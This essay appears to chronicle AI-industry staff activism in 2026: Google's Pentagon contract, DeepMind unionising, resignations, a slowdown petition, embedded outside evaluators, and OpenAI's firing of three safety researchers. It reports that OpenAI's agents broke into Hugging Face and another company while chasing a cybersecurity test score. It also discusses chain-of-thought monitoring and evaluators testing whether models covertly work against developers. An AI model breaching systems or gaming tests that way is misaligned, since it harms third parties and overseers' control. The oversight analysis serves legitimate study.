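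The protests did worry some Pentagon officials. In March the New York Times reported that they were reluctant to rely on Google because of Maven, and that the researchers' signatures on the brief had made them more afraid the company would back out again. This distrust hurt Google commercially, and it may also have encouraged Google's leaders to show that they would not give in to staff a second time.

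On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to reject the classified deal, AFP reported in *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed at four o'clock that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract allows use for any lawful government purpose and obliges Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. It includes a line against using Gemini for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without proper human control, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow it.

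Google never announced the deal internally, and Turner learned of it late that night from a Signal group. Staff were told in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had signed the letter, said workers who raised concerns had mainly been encouraged to trust the leadership, The Next Web reported. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures.

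Turner resigned in June without another job lined up. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, also left over the Pentagon contracts and told colleagues that management had "lost its moral compass", according to TechRadar's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.

Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal and guesses that he never threatened to leave, because a threat would have put at least one binding limit in the contract. That inference is shaky because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on binding limits, so Dean might have made the threat and lost. Turner's estimate of Dean's value has better support, since Pichai tried over several meetings to keep Dean and three colleagues. By early August the four had left to found a company. No public evidence connects their departure to the Pentagon.

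### The DeepMind union

A week after Google signed, DeepMind staff in London asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) that 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed the bid. The unions wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries using its AI, restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

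Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union called management's approach to the talks "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to trigger a ballot covering about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cited WIRED. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the organisers, wrote on 1 December that a vote was coming soon and put the workforce at 1,200.

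Even if the unions win, they may not get to bargain over military work. DeepMind argues that they could negotiate only on matters such as holiday pay and hours, and British law limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to go further. The demand with the best chance is probably the right to refuse a project, because it looks more like a working condition than a ban on military customers does.

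The campaign has already produced a smaller concession. Liguori, who resigned over the lack of human oversight in DeepMind's military contracts, published the researchers' employment agreement, which bans them for life from sharing negative opinions of DeepMind. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that London staff were increasingly frustrated with such limits. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause in existing contracts. As with OpenAI's exit terms in 2024, the company would give up little by making the change.

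### Resignations and broken promises in early 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, in the same week as another researcher who left for very different reasons. In a public letter, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people and organisations to let their values govern their actions. He also wrote that AI was only one of several connected crises endangering the world, and that he wanted to spend time on poetry. He did not object to any particular decision, so Anthropic had nothing specific to answer or change.

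Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing ads in ChatGPT, and gave much more precise reasons in a New York Times essay. People had confided in ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and she worried that ad revenue would give OpenAI a growing reason to break its own rules on how it used those conversations, though she didn't think advertising was always wrong. OpenAI had promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and to stop ads influencing answers. Hitzig suggested other ways to pay for free access, such as charging businesses more, and independent control over how the company used the data. OpenAI went ahead with the ads. Losing one researcher hurt the company less than giving up the revenue would have.

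Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in March over the Pentagon deal. She thought OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its limits, and had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight or weapons that kill without human authorisation. She did not oppose all military uses of AI.

OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team that February. The team's roughly seven members had explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI moved them to other jobs and described the change as a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. The closure mattered less than the end of Superalignment because the team was not researching how to control models, but Mission Alignment was the third group concerned with safety or the mission that OpenAI had dissolved in under two years.

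Anthropic made a more important change on 24 February, three days before the Pentagon's deadline. It had promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The new version dropped the promise to stop unilaterally. Anthropic instead offered published safety goals and regular risk reports, and said it would consider delaying if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

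Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said in an interview that it would not help anyone for the company to stop while competitors raced ahead. The company added that a pause by careful developers could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, publicly defended the change and accepted significant responsibility for it. No staff letter against it became public. The company's argument has some merit, but competitors were racing in 2023 too, and a promise to stop only requires sacrifice when others continue. Employees also lost a written rule they could hold managers to, and a policy with fewer firm promises gives them fewer breaches to report under SB 53.

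### Why Google's staff won less than in 2018

Google's staff have less influence over military contracts than in 2018, when the company let Maven lapse. This is partly because fewer of them protested. About 4% of the workforce signed the Maven letter, while a thousand signatures in 2026 came to about 0.5% of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many people had not heard about the deal.

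The Pentagon also has more suppliers. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all accepted similar terms, which let Google's managers present the terms as normal. But the Pentagon found a replacement in 2018 too, and the availability of rivals neither stopped Google from withdrawing then nor made Anthropic sign in 2026.

Google's military contracts have grown but are still tiny next to its revenue. Maven was worth $15 million to the company, and IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* put the recent AI deals at up to $200 million each, about 0.05% of Alphabet's annual revenue. The possible follow-on work is much larger, since the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for a single autonomous warfare group for fiscal 2027. The possible follow-on work was also much larger in 2018, when Google's sales team hoped for a share of a $10 billion cloud contract.

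The risk of refusing military work has risen most. Officials criticised Google for leaving Maven, but they later tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, and Google was also facing antitrust cases from the same government. Suppose each specialist who quits costs Google $5 million. Forty certain departures would match the value of a $200 million contract, but if managers also expected to lose $2 billion of other business by refusing, it would take 440. Only a few people are publicly known to have resigned over the 2026 deal.

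Management has become firmer as well. It dismissed about 50 people in 2024, closed many of the internal forums where the Maven protest had spread, and signed in 2026 without telling staff. Layoffs have made people more cautious. Still, Google employees can organise on the scale of the Maven protest when their own jobs are at stake. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). More people signed it than signed against Maven, so the closed forums can't fully explain why protests over military contracts have become smaller.

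Higher pay is a weaker explanation. Steinhorn cites good pay and stock options as reasons why only 3.7% of American computing workers belong to a union, compared with 10% in other industries. But DeepMind's researchers are organising even though they are among the best-paid people in the industry. Their equity also gave them little reason to want the deal, because a $200 million contract hardly affects Alphabet's share price. Pay may better explain why so few people resigned.

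The nature of the work has probably reduced employees' leverage more than their pay has. In 2018 engineers could refuse to build the Maven software, but in 2026 the Pentagon wanted access to Gemini, which already existed, so objectors would have to stop working on Gemini to have the same effect. The DeepMind campaign has proposed "research strikes" of this kind. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance, but that staff were not close to striking.

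## The July 2026 petition for a slower pace and the resignation of Jacob Coxon

Google's employees had asked their own managers to turn down particular contracts. In July 2026, more than 1,000 people at competing labs petitioned the US government for a way to slow the whole industry down if that became necessary, which no lab could provide alone. Several of their bosses signed too. Six weeks later, one of the signers, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

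### What the petition asked for

On 21 July, a week before the petition, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

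*Pacing the Frontier*, a three-paragraph petition published on 28 July 2026, starts from the labs' belief that they may soon automate AI research, with models doing much of the work of building better models. Progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signers argue that society may need "the option to buy time". But they say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

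The petition doesn't specify what the tools would be. A workable scheme would presumably need a way for each side to check that the others had slowed down. It would also need legal protection, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised this problem when he signed.

The petition does not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagreed about a great deal could sign it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvised in a crisis.

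Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, accused the signers of putting their case too mildly. He wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this much about its safety. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz conceded that the letter was deliberately vague but defended the choice, arguing that a blunter one would have attracted fewer signatures and fewer senior signers.

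### Who signed

The list had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed. So did Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer. Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer also signed. Some people who had challenged their employers in earlier years signed too, including Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, and Sofia Liguori of the DeepMind campaign. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing.

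Andrew Trask compared the first evening's signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduced the results:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is probably too high for DeepMind, because the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as a security executive in its cloud business. All three shares would also have risen a little over the following days. Even so, only about 3% of OpenAI's staff signed this petition, compared with about 97% for the letter that brought Altman back in 2023. The company had grown more than tenfold in between, and the 2023 signers thought their jobs were at stake.

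*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list saved on the first day, in which 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. That is a much smaller proportion than on the Right to Warn letter, where every current OpenAI employee who signed withheld their name, but still a lot for a petition that their own executives had signed. Some may dislike publicity, while others may have doubted that their managers would approve as warmly as the executives did.

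### A petition that management liked

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition within a day. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, and Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive had signed. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) carried a statement to CNN in which Anthropic said it was glad to see "broad agreement" on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment.

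The petition therefore fails the first test of a check, which is that leadership opposed the demand. Anthropic had itself called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, nearly eight weeks earlier, so its staff did not persuade it to take that position. The companies also gave up nothing, because the petition contained no requests of them. The signers did not threaten to leave, so leadership did not have to weigh losing staff against agreeing. OpenAI's role in the drafting makes it hard to know what its employees would have requested on their own.

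The signers had a good reason to go to the government. Anthropic had argued in February that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. If that is right, employees who could stop their own lab would mostly help its rivals. A government that could bind every lab at once would remove that objection, and labs might even welcome being stopped if their competitors had to stop too.

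Several signers also hoped to show each other how widely people shared the worry. John Schulman, now at the AI lab Thinking Machines, wrote that the petition "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. People who would accept a slowdown may keep quiet if they think their rivals would refuse one. A Google researcher who sees 350 signatures from OpenAI learns that at least some people at a rival lab are worried too.

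The endorsements could also be useful later. If OpenAI lobbies Congress against a bill that would delay a profitable model, employees and politicians can quote the company's own statement back to it. The former employees who wrote to the attorneys general in 2025 did this with Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress. The companies' reaction to a binding proposal will be better evidence of their sincerity than their reaction to a petition.

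The petition may have had an earlier effect, according to one report. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) mentions the petition and then says that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training "partly in response to this", while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. "This" may mean the petition or the wider alarm about AI. The petition is an unlikely cause in OpenAI's case, because Altman was already discussing a pause when the petition came out, and he said the break-in had forced the pause.

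The pause also lasted only some weeks. On 28 August, a month after the petition, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, the most capable model it had released. OpenAI also had strong reasons to pause without any prompting from staff, since its own models had just attacked other companies.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He had spent about three years in the industry, most of it at OpenAI, and had joined Anthropic four months earlier. He signed the petition in July, and on 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry.

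Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He urged researchers at other labs to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

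Coxon's argument was more careful than the headlines. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, and that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop this kind of AI. He did not accuse either lab of faking its safety work. The belief Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff had already worried a commenter on Kovarik's post.

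Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned. Staff must stay six months before any of it vests, and he left two months short of that, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He would have reached six months in early November, shortly before the company's shares began trading. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Mills did not report how much the grant was worth.

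Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, so he gave up only part of his financial interest in AI. It seems far-fetched that he warned about Anthropic to help OpenAI, since he criticised OpenAI in the same post and was, if anything, harsher about its staff. He also lost the grant, so it is hard to argue that he exaggerated the power of AI to raise the grant's value, as sceptics often suspect of people at labs who talk about extinction.

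Mills' article calls Coxon a whistleblower, and he was one in the broad sense that he warned the public about a danger. But he didn't reveal any documents or describe any broken rules, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought fear of OpenAI and China could be excessive, and that it helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

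So Anthropic had no particular decision to reverse, just as it had none when Mrinank Sharma resigned in February. Losing one researcher after four months also could not have hurt it much. Any influence Coxon had came from the audience for his post, which had more than 115 million views by the next day.

### Colleagues, doubters and Congress

Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said in a personal capacity that AI developers as a group believed their technology could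 cause human extinction, and that the most senior people were the most concerned.

When Leike criticised OpenAI in 2024, the people who supported his account spoke to reporters anonymously. Hubinger and Marks, unusually, used their own names, at a company about to sell shares to the public. They could probably do so because their chief executive had been saying similar things for years, which also means they were not defying anybody. They asked for no change at Anthropic and, unlike Coxon, both thought they should keep working there.

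In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out that others had said the same thing before Coxon. Nolan cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Coxon probably got more attention because the Hugging Face break-in was recent and colleagues still at the company confirmed what he said. Anthropic had also largely escaped such criticism until then, so his resignation was more surprising than another one from OpenAI would have been.

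Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is true of some of them, but he did not say how likely they think it is. Hubinger's estimate covers a longer period and is a personal judgment. The two colleagues who confirmed Coxon's claim both work on safety, a job that attracts people who worry about AI. The petition shows that concern extends well beyond the safety teams, but it doesn't measure the signers' views on extinction.

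The most direct doubt came from a senior Democrat on a congressional committee, quoted anonymously in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026): "I think he's wrong". The lawmaker said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

Within three days of the warning, dozens of others in Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch." Senator Bernie Sanders said he and a colleague would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on the subject.

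Republicans controlled both chambers, and Solender found no sign that their House leaders, who decide what comes to a vote, considered AI a pressing matter. The House had four working days left before a six-week break for the midterm elections, and the Speaker planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority.

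Coxon still got a quicker response from politicians than any earlier departing employee in this history. Solender credited him with starting the rush, and none of the proposals depended on his former employer's goodwill. But a member of Congress can promise a bill quickly, while the international effort the petition had asked for would take much longer and need the administration's support.

### Two promises to let outsiders in

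Amodei wrote an essay on pacing, and Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a lab with continuing access to its models and staff. They would have the same access as employees. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Altman made a matching pledge to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

Giving outsiders an employee's access would be a large change. Labs have let outsiders test models for years, but usually for a limited time and with limited information about how the company trains and uses them. An outsider with an employee's access could read internal messages, ask engineers difficult questions informally, and notice problems that managers had not thought to mention.

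The only evidence that Coxon helped bring about the pledges is their timing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects Altman's promise with the Hugging Face attack, public worry about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's decision to set up such a programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the promise as a response to Anthropic. Neither mentions pressure from staff. Coxon's post added to the public worry, so he may have helped indirectly.

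Competition explains OpenAI's pledge better. The Brookings author's idea that breakaway firms put pressure on the companies their founders left had found little support until then, but OpenAI matched a safety promise that its former employees had made first. The people who left in 2020 may therefore have had more to do with the pledge than anyone working at OpenAI in 2026.

According to an unconfirmed report, Anthropic had moved its next training run to January. If this is true, it would be a much more expensive step, because each month without a new model gives competitors time to catch up and the company was preparing to sell shares. But labs also postpone training when they are short of chips or an experiment has failed, so even a confirmed delay would count in the employees' favour only if somebody showed that they had caused it.

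### What OpenAI signed in November

OpenAI announced the first version of its programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026). It had signed agreements with four outside organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
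- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test the systems that monitor the models.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own tests pick up deception, manipulation and gaming of the scoring.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

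Mowshowitz thought all four were good choices, though Goodfire's role looked to him like ordinary contract work. The assessors get material that outsiders rarely see, including unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings just because they are unflattering. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal.

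Critics objected that the assessors could see far less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said such conversations "help you find your blind spots." None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

The rules on those conversations matter most for safety-motivated staff. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI knows that managers cut a safety test short and wants to tell someone independent. If the engineer is on OpenAI's approved list, they can speak to Apollo. If not, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo then cannot publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so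 and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

These terms reasonably protect OpenAI from having an assessor publish office gossip as fact, but they also mean that an employee who is not on the list cannot raise a concern with Apollo privately. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in October, so staff had a fresh reason to be careful about what their employer heard. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the firings as a warning about leaving companies to supervise themselves. Some employees can still take the most serious concerns to California's attorney general under SB 53.

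OpenAI defended the programme. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors and had signed the petition in July, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

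Altman had promised employee-like access and had not said that it would come later. Still, starting small is a fair way to run a pilot, especially when the assessors will handle secrets that a rival or a foreign government would like to steal. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the September pledge and instead presented the programme as meeting commitments under an accord with the White House. He read this as a retreat, but hoped that the pilot would be a step towards the original promise. He also gave OpenAI credit for voluntarily doing something useful.

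Outside assessors can still tell the public things that employees can't. NPR cited a recent METR report, which found that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development significantly and prompted new calls for regulation. Many people at Anthropic must have known about the speed-up already, but METR could publish the finding without risking a job or a share grant.

The agreements with Apollo and Transluce run for months or weeks, however, while an employee's access does not expire after six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its project an "initial exercise", and OpenAI will decide whether another follows.

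## OpenAI in autumn 2026: a retreat by its president and the firing of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. The next day Semafor reported, based on internal Slack messages, that OpenAI employees had won an argument with the company's president, Greg Brockman.

### Brockman backs down

The argument seems to have been about politics, not the release of a model. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) begins on 1 June, when the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of a company blog post on AI policy and politics. The subject was awkward because Brockman was personally a major funder of Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI. Safety-motivated staff had good reason to care, since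 many of them thought only governments could slow the whole industry, and campaigns against regulation make it less likely that governments will.

Brockman must have opposed what the staff wanted, since he backed down, but other leaders may have agreed with them. Backing down probably cost OpenAI no revenue and delayed no product. The episode was only four months old when Lovely reported it, so it's too early to say whether the concession will last. The Slack messages are good evidence that employees objected, but weaker evidence of why Brockman gave way. A president also hears privately from lawyers and colleagues, and the midterm elections, then five months away, may have influenced him too.

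At best, then, employees changed a decision about the company's politics. Like OpenAI's reversal on exit agreements in 2024, this was probably an easy concession. But the episode shows that in June OpenAI's staff could still challenge a senior leader in writing on the company's own system, by which time Google had closed many of the forums where its employees used to do the same.

### The three researchers

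Two of the researchers OpenAI fired, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on a safety method that the company's newest models were making harder to use. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI systems can read it for signs that a model is planning to cheat or deceive someone. The method works only while the text reflects what the model is really doing, a property researchers call monitorability.

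A lab may have to give up some performance to preserve monitorability. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a September press article about OpenAI's new model, Astra, which reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning steps less visible to people. A lab that avoided such designs on its own would have a weaker model to sell, so the researchers wanted competing labs to agree on limits.

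Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI to study monitorability. He co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and helped look for the cause of the decline in Astra-class models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, he became the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to investigate. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which OpenAI brought in as an embedded evaluator about six weeks after firing him. He also worked on the Hugging Face investigation and was coordinating the attempt to get several companies to commit to monitorability.

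The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, credits her with coining the term "pacing", which the July petition popularised. By then 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition.

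### Why they say OpenAI fired them

A week after the Journal's report, each of them gave a different reason on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, or put anything in writing. In his account of the meeting, quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

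Balesni said OpenAI told him on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denied doing so. He called the stated reasons for the firings a pretext and wrote that OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Wang's case was about an executive's email. She had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and messages to the executive kept appearing among her own with nothing to tell them apart. She says she accidentally opened a sensitive one and told the executive within minutes.

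### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has mostly described the firings in general terms. It first said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader praised their contribution to safety and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

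On 23 October, the Journal published an investigation that also appeared as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). According to Free Press Journal's summary, OpenAI started looking for a leak after the September article about Astra. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, reportedly using disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected them of passing on details of its model designs.

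### What neither side has shown

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, and according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), it didn't directly answer a reporter who asked which policies they had broken. OpenAI called their conduct a "pattern of misconduct", which might mean that each of them broke the rules repeatedly or that three separate cases added up to a pattern. The difference matters most for Wang, because opening an email in an inbox that the IT department had failed to disconnect is much less serious than sending model designs to an outsider, though OpenAI may have evidence that she did more than that.

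The researchers haven't disproved the accusations either. They deny being the source of the Astra article and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. But they also write that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so he did share materials, and OpenAI may think he removed too little. Their letter came out two weeks before the Journal's Signal story and does not mention Greenblatt or disappearing messages. Many people use such messages for ordinary privacy, but they also lose records that might have cleared them.

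The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI's policies were clear. OpenAI says they were. The researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its policies "in real time", and that Korbak followed them as they stood at the time. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the policy and its date, which would not reveal anything about its models.

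The letter argues that they had no motive to leak to the press, because the Astra article undermined their own work on getting companies to limit such designs. This is plausible, since publicizing a technique that improves performance encourages rivals to copy it. But a leak might also have embarrassed OpenAI into dropping the design. The argument also doesn't apply to private messages, since someone could have told Greenblatt about a design without speaking to a journalist.

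The case for retaliation rests on timing and on the subject of the researchers' work. All three had posted on X in September to call for pacing or to raise safety concerns, and they were campaigning inside OpenAI for limits on something that improved its best model. However, OpenAI had endorsed the July petition, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed it, so the researchers are unlikely to have lost their jobs just for wanting a slower pace. Retaliation for their work on monitorability, or for talking to outsiders about it, is more plausible. Pachocki has said publicly that he wants to prevent a race into models that nobody can monitor. In a commentary with Amber Scorah and the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, Koch noted that OpenAI released Astra two days after Pachocki said this, although the company's own paper described it as harder to monitor.

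Wang wrote that they were not the first people to leave OpenAI "under suspicious circumstances". In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak after he had complained to the board about security. In early 2026 it fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. These repeated disputes make it somewhat more likely that the firings were retaliation. But OpenAI has around 10,000 employees and will sometimes have ordinary reasons to fire one who has criticised it.

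### The letter and the reaction to it

On 8 October the researchers published their letter, which they had addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They didn't ask for their jobs back or for an inquiry into the firings. They made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep Altman's promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators, and should not use the firings as a pretext to step back from working with them.
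- It should preserve the monitorability of frontier models, and hold back from developments that reduce it further for as long as safety depends on it.
- It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

OpenAI said in its memo that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, so the letter did not overcome any declared opposition. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR, but in November it signed METR as one of its four embedded assessors, though with much less access than an employee has. The second recommendation would require the biggest sacrifice, because OpenAI might have to reject a design that performed better. It said it agreed with the "ethos" of preserving monitorability and was investing in it, but it did not promise to reject such a design. As for clear rules,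 the November agreement with Apollo at least lists the employees who may speak freely to the assessors. That is clearer than what Korbak described, but the researchers presumably wanted OpenAI to let more people talk, not fewer.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the firings "outrageous", said they looked like the firing of whistleblowers, and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. That same week California's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and news broke that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those inquiries concerned the companies' safety more generally.

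The researchers probably weren't whistleblowers in the legal sense. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, said he knew of no law protecting people who disclose information to outside safety groups. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, but he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the three. In California, a researcher who wants legal protection therefore has to report a technical problem to the government or to someone inside the company, even if METR would understand it much faster.

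Koch's commentary, which came from people who help AI whistleblowers, contrasted the firings with OpenAI's promises. Brockman had signed a White House accord two days earlier that committed companies to working with an independent evaluator or auditor. OpenAI then, according to the commentary, "reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators". This criticism is slightly unfair, because a company can work with evaluators on agreed terms and still restrict what its staff send them. But it is reasonable in Korbak's case, if he has described it accurately, because OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR.

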